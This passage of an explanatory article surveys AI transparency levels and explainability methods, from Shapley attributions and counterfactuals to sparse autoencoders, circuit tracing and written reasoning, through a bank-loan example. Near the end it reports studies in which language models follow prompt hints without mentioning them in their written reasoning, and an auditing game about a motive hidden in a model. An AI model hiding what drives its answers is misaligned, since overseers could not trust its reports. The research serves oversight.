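# Research gaps in AI transparency: what explainability work neglects beyond the algorithm

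## What does "transparency" mean in AI, and at what levels?

Transparency in AI is the extent to which people can see and understand how an AI system works, what it does when someone uses it, and how organisations build, deploy and govern it. The idea came to AI from politics and business. *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023) traces it partly to the anti-corruption debates of the late 1990s and early 2000s, when reformers pushed for more openness from governments and companies. Transparency now appears in most ethics guidelines for AI, and the European Union has written it into several laws. But people who ask for it often want different things, as the example of a refused loan shows.

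Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model, a program that has learned from past loans which applicants tend to repay, and the model scores a customer too low for a loan. The engineer who maintains the model can inspect all the numbers in it but still cannot explain why they led to this refusal. The loan officer sees the score but does not know whether it accounts for the customer's new job, or what she is allowed to do if she thinks it is wrong. A regulator is less interested in this customer than in whether the model refuses some groups more often than others, and who at the bank is responsible if it does.

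The engineer, the officer and the regulator would all call the system opaque, but solving the engineer's problem might not help the other two. Even with a perfect account of the system's arithmetic, the officer would have little she could read out to the customer, and the regulator would still lack figures on refusals.

### Interpretable models and explanations after the fact

Most technical work on transparency is called explainable AI (XAI), which is research on methods that make AI systems or their outputs understandable to people. Larsson and colleagues borrow a common definition, in which XAI provides "details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". By this definition, a system's explainability is the degree to which someone can give such details or reasons for it.

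Interpretability usually means that a person can follow a model directly. The bank could, for example, use a scorecard that gives an applicant 10 points for every €10,000 of yearly income and 5 for every year in the current job, and subtracts 15 for every missed payment in the last two years. It would lend to anyone with 40 points or more. Someone who earns €40,000, has held a job for three years and has missed two payments scores 40 + 15 − 30 = 25, and gets no loan. The officer can work this out on paper and see that with one fewer missed payment the score would have been exactly 40, enough for a loan. Nobody needs a second tool to explain the scorecard, because the rule is short enough to read.

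Large neural networks are much harder to read, so researchers use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the fact for a model that people cannot understand by itself. A feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to the output. For example, missed payments might account for 60% of a loan refusal and low income for 25%. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the output to change, such as that the bank would have lent if the applicant had missed one payment instead of two. Larsson and colleagues also mention captions, heat maps and "nearest neighbours", which are similar cases shown alongside the one being explained. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that when the stakes are high, people should use an interpretable model instead of trying to explain an opaque one.

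Rudin has good reason for this advice, since a post-hoc explanation can misdescribe the model it is meant to explain. For example, the bank's network might rely heavily on the customer's postcode, while the explanation names missed payments because the two are correlated in the data. The explanation would sound sensible but mislead its readers. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. Rizzo, in a doctoral thesis on explainability, treats it as something that researchers can measure and should not assume.

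A faithful explanation is not necessarily a useful one. A printout of every calculation in the network would be perfectly faithful, but *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (2019), a study by Ansgar Koene and colleagues published by the European Parliamentary Research Service, warns that even experts who can see every step may fail to give a satisfying reason for a particular result. The study also distinguishes understanding a system as a whole (often called global transparency) from understanding one outcome (local transparency), and argues that global understanding is probably of little value for explaining a single outcome. The refused customer wants a local explanation, while the regulator usually wants a global one.

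### How much agreement lies behind the word

Most organisations that wrote ethical guidance on AI in the 2010s favoured transparency. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of principles or guidelines from organisations including companies, governments and professional bodies, and found transparency in 73 of them. It was the most common principle, followed by justice and fairness, which appeared in 68.

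The documents agree less than the count of 73 implies, because Jobin and colleagues grouped eight terms under one heading, among them explainability, interpretability, disclosure, communication and "showing". A company that promises to communicate openly therefore counts the same as a public body that wants to inspect a model's logic. The documents also differ on what to disclose. Some list source code, others the limitations of the system, the data it uses, the laws that apply, the people responsible, the money invested or the possible impact. Most justify transparency as a way to prevent harm and improve AI, while some cite legal needs or public trust and a few cite democratic participation.

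These differences partly reflect who was writing. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, whereas technical solutions were proposed mostly by the private sector. Companies may prefer technical solutions because they can handle them in-house, without giving outsiders the access an audit requires. The sample predates the spread of chatbots, and more than a third of it comes from the United States and the United Kingdom, but it is still strong evidence that the word "transparency" covered many different demands.

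The adjective "algorithmic" has the same trouble, as Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, noticed. To a computer scientist an algorithm is a finite, step-by-step description of how to solve a class of problems. Larsson and Heintz compared that meaning with the European Parliament study, which lists seven things about which someone might demand transparency. In the case of the loan they would be roughly these:

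- data: which past loans the model learned from, and whether they were representative;
- algorithms: how the model turns an application into a score, and how the bank tested it;
- goals: whether the bank tuned the model to avoid defaults, to raise profits or to do something else, and in what order of priority;
- outcomes: whom the bank refused, and with what effects;
- compliance: whether the bank meets the disclosure rules that apply to it;
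- influence: whether anyone bent the results in favour of an interested party;
- usage: which of the customer's personal data the system draws on.

Only one of the seven items is about algorithms because the list is deliberately broad. Koene and colleagues define an algorithmic system as algorithms, data and interface together, so their "algorithmic transparency" covers much more than the algorithm. Larsson and Heintz judge the notion of transparency in XAI to be narrower, and closer to the model, than the one in the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. A policy writer and a machine-learning researcher could therefore both call for algorithmic transparency and mean very different things. Larsson and Heintz recommend "transparency in AI" as the broader term.

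Later work has found more meanings. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) sets out seven definitions from seven perspectives. In research on reproducibility, for instance, transparency means disclosing enough for another team to obtain the same performance from a system; in research on fairness, it means disclosing how the system represents and treats different groups. The bank could meet either definition without meeting the other. Mei and colleagues think the word has too many meanings to express a policy aim or a technical claim by itself, and that policymakers and engineers misunderstand each other as a result. They propose a single ideal, that information about an AI system should suit the person who receives it, relate to what that person has seen the system do, and be honest. *Varieties of transparency* instead recommends that designers take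 all the notions into account.

The term is confusing partly because transparency is a metaphor. When Larsson and Heintz counted publications by research area, physics used the word most, in almost 17,000 publications, and there it generally means that light passes through a material. Applied to institutions and software, the word carries the old assumption that seeing is knowing, so more transparency sounds better before anyone has asked what it is for. The metaphor can also have opposite meanings. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) recalls a distinction between "seeing into" a technology and "seeing through" it. In human-computer interaction research, a transparent tool may be one that the user no longer notices. By that standard, the loan officer's software is most transparent when she has forgotten it is there, which is nearly the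 opposite of what the regulator means by the word.

People who want transparency do not always want it for compatible reasons. *Socially Responsible AI Algorithms* (2021) reports a distinction by Adrian Weller, a machine-learning researcher. A developer wants to understand how the algorithm works, and a user wants to understand what the system is doing and why. A deployer, the organisation that releases the system to the public, wants consumers to feel safe and comfortable using it. The deployer's aim is a problem because a reassuring but false explanation would achieve it. Mei and colleagues include honesty in their ideal for much the same reason, and worry that some popular kinds of explanation could persuade critics to trust an untrustworthy system.

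*AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI* (Söderlund, 2025), a doctoral thesis on European Union law, examines how loosely the word "transparency" is used. It considers AI transparency as an objective, as an ideal of governance, as a tool of governance and, most abstractly, as a "floating signifier", a word that different speakers fill with different content. An instruction to "be transparent" is therefore of little practical use to anyone drafting or obeying a rule unless it specifies what should become visible and to whom.

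### Why people cannot see in

In 2016 Jenna Burrell asked what makes machine-learning systems opaque. As Larsson and colleagues summarise the account, Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies and states. The second arises because many people lack the technical skills, above all the ability to read code, to understand what they are shown. The third is a mismatch between the mathematical procedures of machine learning and the ways humans make sense of things, which hinders even a skilled person with full access.

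The three people at the bank illustrate Burrell's forms reasonably well. The engineer faces the mismatch, and the regulator faces secrecy if the bank will not hand over its records. The loan officer fits less neatly. She cannot read code, but a programming course would not tell her whether the score reflects the customer's new job. She needs a screen that shows this, or a colleague who knows. Burrell's account explains why someone fails to understand a system, and it helps in choosing a remedy, since a disclosure law does nothing about difficult mathematics. It is less useful for identifying who is trying to understand the system and which part they are looking at.

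### Three levels

Haresamudram, Larsson and Heintz (2023) try to fill roughly this gap in *Three Levels of AI Transparency*. They criticize AI research for treating transparency in a fragmented way and often limiting it to the algorithm. They acknowledge considerable efforts to widen the scope, but say that no holistic approach yet covered the AI system, the user and society. They propose that transparency operates on three levels (algorithmic, interaction and social) and that people have to consider all three to build trust in AI.

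The names and scope come from Haresamudram and colleagues. The definitions, audiences and questions in the table are working versions based on the loan example.

| Level | What people can see or understand | Who mainly looks | A typical question about the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic transparency | The workings of a model, or the reasons for its outputs | Engineers, researchers, technical auditors | Which inputs pushed this score below the cut-off? |
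| Interaction transparency | What a system does in use, and how the person using it can question it and act on it | The loan officer; a customer who applies through an app | Does the score reflect the new job, and what can I do if it does not? |
| Social transparency | The use, effects and governance of AI | Organisations, regulators, affected groups, the public | Does the model refuse some groups more often, and who answers for that? |

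Transparency at other levels may not depend on understanding the algorithm, although the word "level" suggests that it does. In the loan example, the regulator can compare refusal rates between groups without understanding the model at all. Koene and colleagues describe a similar test for individuals, in which someone who suspects discrimination has a tester submit the loan application repeatedly, changing one factor at a time, to see whether the decision changes. The test can show that a suspect factor changed the outcome without the bank publishing its code or data. It requires enough access to run the model, but not an account of how the model works inside.

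The customer is harder to place than the engineer or the regulator. Someone who applies through the bank's app is a user of the system, so the interaction level covers them. Someone who applies through a loan officer never uses the software but is still affected by its decision. Murray-Rust and colleagues call such people "decision subjects" and worry that they lose the power to influence what happens to them. In a scheme that runs from system to user to society, decision subjects fall somewhere between user and society. This matters most for contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it reviewed, because the person with the strongest reason to challenge a decision may have no access to the system's interface.

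It is also debatable whether transparency should aim to build trust. Haresamudram and colleagues tie transparency to trust, as do many of the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues read. A smaller number of those guidelines warn that trust in AI may reduce scrutiny of the companies that make it. A regulator who learned through better social transparency that the bank's model was unfair would presumably trust it less, but the transparency would still have served its purpose. The three levels are useful for sorting questions about transparency whether or not the answers build trust.

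### Four facets

Larsson and colleagues divide AI transparency differently, into explanation, mediation, literacy and legal trade-off. Their team includes the researchers who proposed the three levels and four others.

XAI deals with explanation. Mediation is how an explanation reaches a person, including the choice of words, symbols or pictures and the interface that presents them. Larsson and colleagues think research has neglected mediation, and they cite cookie banners and privacy policies in the European Union as a precedent for its failure. Websites show these notices so that people will know how companies collect their data. Several studies indicate that most consumers do not understand the notices, and others suggest that people ignore them because there is so much text.

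Literacy concerns the audience and includes the ability to evaluate AI critically and use it well. Policymakers often recommend it. Larsson and colleagues accept that literacy can empower people, but they warn that relying on it to deal with opaque systems moves the burden of scrutiny from, say, a bank to its customers, who must inform themselves, work out the consequences and act. Finally, the legal trade-off is the balance that law strikes between openness and legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as security and trade secrets.

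The facets are better understood as conditions for transparency than as counterparts to the levels. Larsson and colleagues describe transparency as a process limited by what anyone can know about the system, how people choose to convey it, what the audience can grasp and what the law requires an organisation to reveal. Explanation fits the algorithmic level fairly well, mediation the interaction level and law the social level, but literacy belongs to more than one level. The loan officer needs some of it, and so do the regulator's staff; Larsson and colleagues explicitly mention the expertise of oversight bodies.

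A letter telling a customer why the bank refused a loan can fail at several points. Some method has to produce a reason, somebody has to put it into words, the customer has to be able to understand it, and a bank that would rather keep quiet has to be obliged to send it. From the outside, these failures look much alike. Murray-Rust and colleagues borrow a distinction from the transparency scholar David Heald: transparency is nominal when the information is available, and effective only when the people it is meant for can understand and use it. Levels help to show where research is missing, but the facets are probably more useful for finding out why a particular disclosure did no good.

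### When the same name means something else

The names of the levels are themselves ambiguous, and anyone who searches the literature by keyword will soon collect papers on unrelated subjects.

The word "algorithmic" is ambiguous even within computing. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, whose account *Contextual Trust* (2023) summarises, distinguishes three kinds of transparency in computational systems and uses the word for only one of them. Algorithmic or functional transparency is knowledge of the high-level rules that a system follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of the code that carries out those rules, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, including the input, the hardware and the result. Creel argues that knowledge of one kind does not always bring knowledge of another. The bank's engineer, for example, might have the code but no log of the run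 that refused this customer. All three kinds fall within the algorithmic level of the three-level scheme.

"Interaction transparency" has an older, different meaning in *Social transparency in networked information exchange* (2012), by Stuart and colleagues, which presents a framework for online networks, not specifically AI. Its examples of "social transparency" are real names on social networks, feeds of friends' activities, traces of other people's re-use of content and visualisations of how a team interacts. Murray-Rust and colleagues summarise the framework's three parts: identity transparency shows who is exchanging information, content transparency shows what has happened to the information, and interaction transparency lets someone observe the actions in an exchange. In the bank, interaction transparency in this sense would let the loan officer see that two colleagues had discussed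 the application the day before. As a level of AI transparency, the term refers to the officer's own dealings with the scoring system.

"Social transparency" causes the most confusion, because a third group has used it within explainable AI. In *Expanding Explainability* (2021), Upol Ehsan and colleagues apply it to notes that accompany an AI output and record who did what with it, when and why. The officer might find, next to the refusal, a note that a senior colleague had overruled a similar one in March because the model ignored seasonal income. Here, such notes are called 4W records, after the four question words, and "social transparency" means the wider level of use, effects and governance, which includes them.

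There are decent reasons for putting them there. A 4W record shows how people in an organisation use the model, not how the model works. The organisation is also one of the audiences for transparency. Data Responsibly's *Core Aspects of Transparency* includes the managers who oversee algorithmic tools among the five groups that algorithms affect. *Through the Looking-Glass* (2024), a study of AI systems that handle knowledge inside companies, draws a similar line. It defines system transparency as information about how the system works, what data it consumes and how it extracts and presents knowledge, and it treats questions about how people in the organisation produce and use knowledge, and how the system fits into their work, as social ones.

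The case for placing the note at the interaction level is nearly as strong. The note is meant to help a user at a screen decide whether to accept or reject one output. Nobody outside the bank sees it, so the regulator and the public learn nothing from it.

The effect of transparency depends largely on who can read the records and whose conduct they show. Murray-Rust and colleagues give the example of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs whose design kept workers from sharing information about the jobs they took. Two researchers, Lilly Irani and Six Silberman, responded with Turkopticon, a tool that showed workers how the people commissioning the work behaved, especially when they behaved badly. Workers could then compare notes and act together for better jobs, which gave them a check on people with more power than they had. A 4W record that an auditor could open would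 provide a similar check, but one that only the loan officer can see is much more like an ordinary aid to using the software.

The choice of level also affects any tally of what research has neglected. Counting 4W records as social makes work at that level look more active than it is for regulators or the public, who would learn nothing from most of them. Classifying them under interaction instead would make research on users look richer and remove one of the few direct links between the social level and explainable AI.

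## What does explaining the algorithm leave unanswered?

*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) lists several families of methods for explaining models: feature attribution, counterfactual explanations, methods that look for concepts inside a model, analyses of its internal computations, and the reasoning that language models write out. All work at the algorithmic level. An engineer who wanted to know why the bank's model refused the customer would get a different kind of answer from each, and would have to check each answer in a different way.

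### Dividing up the score

Researchers usually calculate feature attributions with a rule from game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint profit among players. In machine learning, the players are the model's inputs, and the amount to divide is the difference between this customer's score and a typical one.

Suppose the bank's model gives a typical applicant a score of 60, and the bank lends to anyone with at least 50. High debt alone would lower the typical applicant's score to 50, and a short time in the current job alone would lower it to 56. The refused customer has both problems and scores 40. Separately, the problems lower the score by 10 and 4 points, but together they lower it by 20, and it isn't obvious which of them to attribute the extra 6 points to.

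Shapley's rule is to add the features one at a time, in every possible order, and average each feature's effect. If debt comes first, it lowers the score from 60 to 50, and short tenure then lowers it to 40. If tenure comes first, it lowers the score from 60 to 56, and debt then lowers it to 40. Debt's share is therefore the average of −10 and −16, which is −13. Tenure's share is the average of −10 and −4, which is −7. The two shares add up to the full 20-point drop.

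For a model with d features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features. The term v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S have the customer's values. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, each fraction is one half.

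The rule is popular because it is the only one that meets four reasonable conditions, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) sets out. The shares add up to the gap, features with identical effects get equal shares, a feature that never changes the score gets a share of zero, and when two models are added together, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the two models. Calculating the shares exactly can take a lot of computation, since twenty features can form more than a million sets. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is intractable in general, so programs such as SHAP usually estimate the shares from a sample of sets.

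The customer could easily misread the numbers even when they are exactly right. An ordinary job tenure would raise her score from 40 to 50, which is enough, with her debts unchanged. Lower debts would also be enough, and would raise it to 56. But debt's share is nearly twice tenure's, so she might conclude that she has to pay off her debts. She can't work out either new score from the shares, because they only divide up a 20-point fall and don't show how to recover the 10 points she needs. If she adds tenure's 7 points back to her score, she gets 47, which looks like another refusal.

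The shares also depend on whom the bank compares her with. If that person has the same high debts but an ordinary job tenure, and therefore scores 50, debt's share becomes zero and tenure's becomes −10. This reverses the ranking of the two features, even though the customer and the model haven't changed.

Analysts can fill in the features that are "absent" from a set in many ways, such as using one reference case, drawing values from the whole dataset, or drawing only values that fit the features already present. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight such variants on five datasets about risk, including credit and fraud. Some ways of filling in values produce people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old pensioner. *RelShap* (2026) presents a method that leaves out these impossible combinations. This changed the ranking of the features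 even when the researchers computed every value exactly, because the ordinary ranking had partly reflected the model's outputs for impossible people.

To test whether an attribution is faithful, researchers often delete features in order of their supposed importance and measure how quickly the model loses confidence. They can also run an insertion test, which starts with no features and adds them back. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran both tests on eight variants. The one with a fixed baseline of zero did best on deletion. The one that did best on insertion compares each case with others that received a particular model output, and its explanations changed a lot when the inputs changed slightly. No variant did best on every measure or made fraud analysts more accurate.

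These tests have their own weakness, because deleting a feature means replacing it with something else. If the replacement creates an input unlike anything the model saw in training, the model's reaction may reveal little about how it normally works. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines faithfulness by two conditions. The attribution must predict, within a stated margin of error, what happens when researchers intervene on the inputs, and the model's training must have covered that kind of intervention. Many deletion tests check only the first condition.

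### Naming a change that would alter the result

Counterfactual explanations are closer to what the customer wants. She could learn that the bank would have lent to her if she had been in her job for an ordinary length of time, or if she had owed less. The basic check is to change the application accordingly, run the model again and see whether it approves the loan, which makes these explanations easier to verify than most claims about a neural network.

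However, the check covers only the model the bank uses today. The customer may need a year to build up an ordinary job tenure, and by then the bank may have retrained the model. Her new score would be exactly 50 under the old model, so if the new model scored her even one point lower, the bank would refuse her again, even though she had followed the advice.

How often this happens depends on what the lender changes. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) trained neural networks on four datasets and produced counterfactuals with eight methods, six of which were designed to survive changes to the model. They tested these counterfactuals against eight kinds of change. On a breast-cancer dataset, 94% of the counterfactuals from the APΔS method stayed valid after small random adjustments to the network's parameters, but only 11% did after the researchers retrained the network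 on the same data from a different random starting point.

The collapse doesn't contradict APΔS's mathematical guarantee, which covers only small adjustments. Those adjustments changed about 1% of the networks' predictions on average, whereas retraining on resampled data changed almost 5%. The breast-cancer result is the worst case. On HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit, about 95% of the method's counterfactuals remained valid on average across all eight kinds of change. A lender would have to test its own model, and its own way of updating it, before making promises to applicants.

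More durable advice tends to require larger changes from the applicant. In every test, at least 99.4% of the counterfactuals from a method called RobX survived, but its most cautious setting recommended the largest changes on all four datasets. In the loan example, it might recommend that the customer reduce her debts well below the level that would win approval today. A bank has to decide how much extra effort to ask of people in return for more certainty, which it can't settle by measuring faithfulness.

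The same problem can arise before the bank retrains anything. Several models may fit the bank's past loans about equally well, and *ElliCE* (2026) points out that a counterfactual that works for one of them can fail for another. Missing information can also make a counterfactual fail. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) found that when one of the applicant's details was missing, the median share of recommendations that remained valid was 86% for methods built to be robust and 71% for the others.

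### Looking inside the model

Attributions and counterfactuals relate a model's inputs to its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability traces how the model's internal parts produce those outputs. Most of this work now concerns large language models, which turn text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each stage of processing. Individual activations are hard to interpret because one artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and stores each one as a direction across many neurons.

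A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a smaller network that tries to recover those directions. It converts an activation x into a much longer list z that consists mostly of zeros, and then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training minimises the error in the rebuilt activation plus a penalty for using many directions at once. Researchers, or another language model, then label each direction based on the texts that activate it, for example "legal terminology". The output is a list of the labelled directions that were active at a given moment.

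It is hard to tell whether these features belong to the model or are artefacts of the method, because nobody knows the model's true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by making artificial activations from 3,200 directions they had chosen. In the more realistic of two settings, where some features were far more common than others, all four SAE designs reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%.

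Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary SAEs on real language models with versions whose training was restricted. In one version, the directions started at random and could move only slightly during training. Its features were almost as easy to describe as those of a fully trained SAE (0.87 against 0.90 on an automated test) and just as useful for editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72). With tens of thousands of features, some will probably match any given concept by chance. The comparison is slightly more favorable to SAEs than these figures suggest, because versions with completely frozen parts were much worse at reconstructing the activations. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, and explicitly not as a verdict against SAEs.

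The tests seem to be a large part of the problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the standard set of SAE benchmarks and found two measures on which scores could fall as an SAE received more training. Taken literally, those scores would rank an SAE that had learned nothing above a trained one. When Chanin compared similar versions of one design, only seven of 34 measures could reliably tell them apart. Some of the reported progress in SAE design may therefore be noise.

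*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 SAE features with the effect of adjusting those features directly. The scores gave a modest indication of which features mattered (a correlation of about 0.26 to 0.28), but almost no indication of whether a feature raised or lowered the result. In the loan example, that would be like learning that job tenure mattered but not whether longer tenure helped.

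### Tracing a circuit

A list of features doesn't show how they interact. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic study these interactions using a method introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. They build a "replacement model", in which more readable components stand in for parts of the original, and record which features influence which others on a particular prompt in a diagram called an attribution graph.

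In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They asked it to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly answered "Austin". The graph suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. A shortcut also ran alongside these two steps.

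A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues intervened in the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model produced other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the output to "Sacramento". These results are much stronger evidence than a plausible diagram, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and got the effect they predicted.

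*MechRL* (2026) describes another common way to test a circuit, in which researchers overwrite everything outside it with activations from a corrupted input and measure how much the model's prediction changes. A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the model's prediction perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, warns that a graph can be perfectly consistent with the replacement model and still mispredict the original model's behavior.

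Lindsey and colleagues report that circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successes captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, people also needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. They spent part of that time working out what each feature did, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since automated in *ADAG*.

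### Turning activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that uses words instead of diagrams. It trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt version is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information. In Anthropic's models, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the originals.

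Rebuilding activations accurately from the descriptions doesn't show that the descriptions are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they often contained false details about the text the model was reading, although they usually got the theme roughly right. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a harsher test on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which the researchers started training from deliberately false descriptions. The finished system rebuilt activations almost as well as a normal one (68% of the variance against 70%), but more than 99% of its statements were implausible. One possible reason is that nearly all the descriptions correctly quoted the last word of the text, which may be most of what the second copy needs to rebuild the activations.

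Anthropic's larger system did better. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* quotes Anthropic's own figures, in which 64% of the system's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for recurring themes and confirming them by other means. This is sensible advice, but it means the most readable account of a model's internals provides leads that someone still has to check.

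### Reasoning that the model writes out

Language models can also write out steps in ordinary language before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. If the bank used a language model to read applications, the model might write that the customer's debts were high and her job was new, and then recommend refusing her application. Anyone can read these steps, and they look like a record of how the model reached its recommendation.

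*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) counts such a text as faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on for its answer. One test is to add a hint to the prompt, such as a note that a senior colleague expects a refusal, and compare the answers with and without it. If the note changes the answer but the written reasoning mentions only debt and tenure, the reasoning has left out information the model relied on. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) in which language models often followed a hint without mentioning it.

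*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the activations of nine open models to estimate when each had settled on an answer, and compared this with when the answer appeared in the text. The two points often differed, most commonly because the model had settled early and went on producing steps. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) examined reasoning that did influence the answer, and found that models generally did not acknowledge the influence when asked. Follow-up questions are therefore not a dependable way to check what influenced an answer.

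Training is a likely reason for these failures. As *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) explains, developers of reasoning models mostly reward them for correct final answers. The developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, rewarded correct answers and the right format but did not directly consider the content of the reasoning. This training favours text that helps the model reach the right answer, whether or not the text is a valid derivation.

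Some of the evidence is more encouraging. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, as it might for a long calculation. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* calls written reasoning an imperfect but not useless means of oversight, and the nine models it tested were much smaller than the best current ones. This is still bad news for the bank, because refusing someone with high debts and a new job probably doesn't take a long chain of steps, so a model could reach the decision without using the reasons it writes down.

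### Where these methods earn their keep

Algorithm-level explanations can still be useful to engineers, because most of the failures above would do more harm to the customer than to an engineer. An engineer can treat an explanation as a hypothesis, test it in an afternoon and drop it if it is wrong. The customer can't test it without access to the model, and may spend a year acting on bad advice.

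An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues converted its activations into text descriptions and found references to the foreign language well before it appeared in the output, and often before anything in the prompt suggested it. This made them suspect the training data. They later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. The descriptions were unreliable in their details, but the investigation succeeded because the researchers could check the training data.

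Anthropic also used the method in a game where an automated auditor tries to discover a hidden motive that researchers have trained into a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor still failed in most attempts, but it succeeded 12–15% of the time with the method and less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

Practitioners seem to value these tools for similar reasons. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people who had used explainability methods, and about half named debugging as a goal. Roughly three-quarters said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately, but 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The sample is small, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond.

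Some explainability research doesn't need a practical user. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, although it produces one word at a time, often had features for a possible rhyme active before it began the line, and that changing those features changed the ending. This is a discovery about how such models work, and it would be odd to criticise it for not helping a practical user such as a loan officer. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who otherwise criticise explainability research severely, exempt the scientific study of model internals. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, want to abandon much of the field's present programme but accept that its tools are useful for debugging.

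Afroogh and colleagues object more fundamentally to post-hoc explanation. They argue that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be the model itself, so the model would not have been opaque in the first place. This is a fair point about any simpler model that claims to stand in for the whole, but it is less convincing against an explanation that makes a narrow claim. It is completely true of the bank's model that the customer would have got the loan with an ordinary job tenure, and confirming this doesn't require reproducing the model. The explanation leaves out a great deal, as do most explanations that people give each other.

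### How people explain things to each other

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out what people expect of an explanation. Miller complained that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about this, although the experts who understand a model best are poor judges of what will help a layperson.

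Miller found that explanations are contrastive. People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they don't mention the alternative. Explanations are also selected. An event may have countless causes, and people pick out one or two, influenced by what seems abnormal or relevant. Explanations are social too. One person passes knowledge to another, usually in conversation, and adapts it to what the other believes. Miller adds that probabilities satisfy people less than causes do. The customer would learn little from hearing that 80% of applicants like her are refused.

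Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that identifies insects and spiders. A user asks why it labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle, and the program replies that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. It leaves out the eyes and wings, which also differ. The user then asks how it counted the legs and why it did not consider an octopus, and each reply builds on the one before.

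The methods described above have some of these properties but not others.

| Method | Contrastive? | Selected? | Social? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Partly: it compares the case with a baseline, which the analyst usually chooses | No: every feature gets a share, though a screen may show only the largest | No |
| Counterfactual explanation | Yes: it contrasts the actual result with a different one | Partly: it names a few changes, usually chosen because they are small | No |
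| SAEs and circuits | Partly: researchers can swap one feature for another and compare the answers | Partly: researchers prune and group features by their effect | No: specialists have to interpret them |
| Written reasoning | Sometimes, if the user asks for a comparison | Yes, but it may omit what actually mattered | Partly: the user can ask more, but the replies may be unfaithful too |

The contrast matters in the loan example. Suppose the customer asks why the bank refused her when it lent to her sister, who has the same debts. The sister has been in her job for years and scores 50. This is the comparison that gave debt a share of zero and tenure the full −10, so a Shapley value can answer the question if somebody finds out what she is asking before choosing the baseline. The usual comparison with a typical applicant would attribute most of the refusal to debt, even though the sisters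 have the same debts.

A model's written reasoning comes closest to an ordinary human explanation, because it gives a few selected reasons and allows a conversation. But it is also one of the hardest methods to trust as a record of what the model did. How far faithfulness to the model should take priority over these human qualities is a separate dispute.

### What a perfect explanation would leave open

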